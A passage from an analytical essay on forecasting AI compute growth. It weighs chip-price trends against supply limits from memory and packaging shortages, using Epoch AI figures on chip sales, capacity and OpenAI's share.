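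The chip prices in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also exclude the substantial cost of servers, networks and buildings. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 costs about $43,000, whereas dealers were asking $68,000 per GPU for complete B300 servers. A $10 billion hardware budget buys about 233,000 GPUs at the first price and 147,000 at the second. If the rest of the server always made up the same proportion of the total cost, using chip prices would overstate how much compute a budget buys, but not how fast that amount grows. In 2026, however, ordinary memory was becoming much more expensive, so a fixed allowance based on earlier years would be too small.

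A forecaster makes a more serious error by projecting growth in spending that partly reflects higher prices. If a company's budget rises 50% in a year when prices rise 15%, the compute it buys rises only 30%. A forecaster who extended the 50% rate for ten years and used a price trend from before the shortage would overstate compute in the final year fourfold.

Inflation causes a smaller error of the same kind. Companies announce budgets in current dollars, so the matching growth rate is Epoch AI's 45%, not the 49% in constant dollars. A forecaster who combines growth in nominal budgets with the 49% rate counts general inflation as extra computation and overestimates the total after a decade by about 30%.

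### When chip supply is the limit

The price-based formula assumes that developers can buy as many chips as their budgets allow. In 2026 many couldn't. Demand still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated that November. According to a March entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the 2025 shortage arose because manufacturers had enough processors but were short of high-bandwidth memory and of capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory.

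When production is fixed in the short run, extra money mostly raises prices, so the terms s and h are no longer independent. If the industry spends 50% more and makers deliver only 30% more computing power, performance per dollar falls 13%, regardless of engineering progress. Adding a spending trend from the shortage to a price trend from calmer years therefore overestimates how much computation was produced.

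The alternative is to skip dollars and use k, the growth in the computing power that makers deliver:

T = G / (k + a)

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a gap of six orders of magnitude takes 6.9 years to close at the 2.5-fold rate and 4.8 years at the sixfold rate. The price-based formula, using the sales-weighted price trend and spending growth of 2.5-fold a year, implies that compute grows 3.7-fold a year and the gap closes in 5.7 years. Counting chips instead of dollars adds 1.1 years, more than the 0.7-year spread between resale, launch and sales-weighted prices, so the objection is strong in the short run.

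Using the stock of chips instead of sales shortens the wait to six years, because Epoch AI's *AI chip production* put growth in total available capacity at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The stock is the more relevant measure for the next year or two, since a training run can use old chips as well as new ones. But if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow to that rate.

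Epoch AI's sales data also show where the growth came from. The first row of this table is converted to a yearly rate, because the data begin in the first quarter of 2023:

| Period | Spending on chips | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 to 2023 Q4 | 6.6-fold | 0.96-fold | 6.4-fold |
| 2023 Q4 to 2024 Q4 | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 2024 Q4 to 2025 Q4 | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |

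In 2023, performance per dollar fell slightly, so all the growth in computing power sold came from higher spending. By 2025, gains in performance per dollar contributed more than spending, partly because of the GB300's 4-bit speed. On 8-bit numbers, performance per dollar rose about 1.5-fold in the last year and computing power sold rose 2.3-fold, so spending and performance per dollar contributed about equally. Both supply limits and prices therefore affected growth. Chipmakers were short of memory and packaging, but they got far more computation from what they had by using it in better chips.

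The surge in 2023 is also evidence against treating supply as a fixed limit, because production grew faster that year than in any later year despite a severe shortage of H100s. Supply can also jump when a new product arrives. Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. In its October estimate, Epoch AI found some evidence that growth was slowing further, but the slowdown was not statistically significant and might have been a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, whose sales were not yet counted.

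One developer's compute can grow faster than the industry's if its share rises. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. The quarterly estimates in *AI chip production* add up to about 1.6 million worldwide by the end of 2023, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million two years later. OpenAI's share therefore rose from about 7% to 11%, which added 0.12 OOMs a year to its growth, as much as Epoch AI's launch-price trend. This can't continue for long, because even going from 11% to every AI chip in the world would add less than one OOM.

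Forecasts based on chip counts still depend on prices, because Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's unit sales using assumed prices. If Nvidia's prices rose 15% and the assumed prices stayed the same, a year in which computing power grew 2.2-fold would appear as 2.5-fold growth. Nvidia's occasional disclosures of chip numbers limit how long such an error could last. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI puts most of its estimates within a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An error of that size in the amount of compute would move the forecast date by only two or three months, because a factor of 1.5 is 0.18 OOMs and effective compute is growing by almost 0.9 OOMs a year.

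The capacity estimates count peak arithmetic, which suits a training threshold. Forecasts that depend on how much work AI agents can do, such as those in which AI speeds up its own development, need a measure that includes memory. Epoch AI's November estimate gives rates of 4.6-fold a year for running agents and 2.6-fold a year for 8-bit arithmetic. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same gap takes 5.3 years to close at the first rate and 6.7 years at the second.

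Over a few years, packaging and memory capacity limits how much compute developers can get, so estimates of chips sold are a better input than any price. Over ten or twenty years, makers can build new factories if customers will pay for them, so the limits are customers' budgets and the cost of each unit of computation. The long waits in the third column of the illustration fall in this later period, when recent chip sales are little help in predicting the date. A forecaster could use growth in capacity for the first few years, then switch to spending and a price trend. The price trend would have to start from a year without a large scarcity premium, or the shortage would inflate later prices in the forecast.
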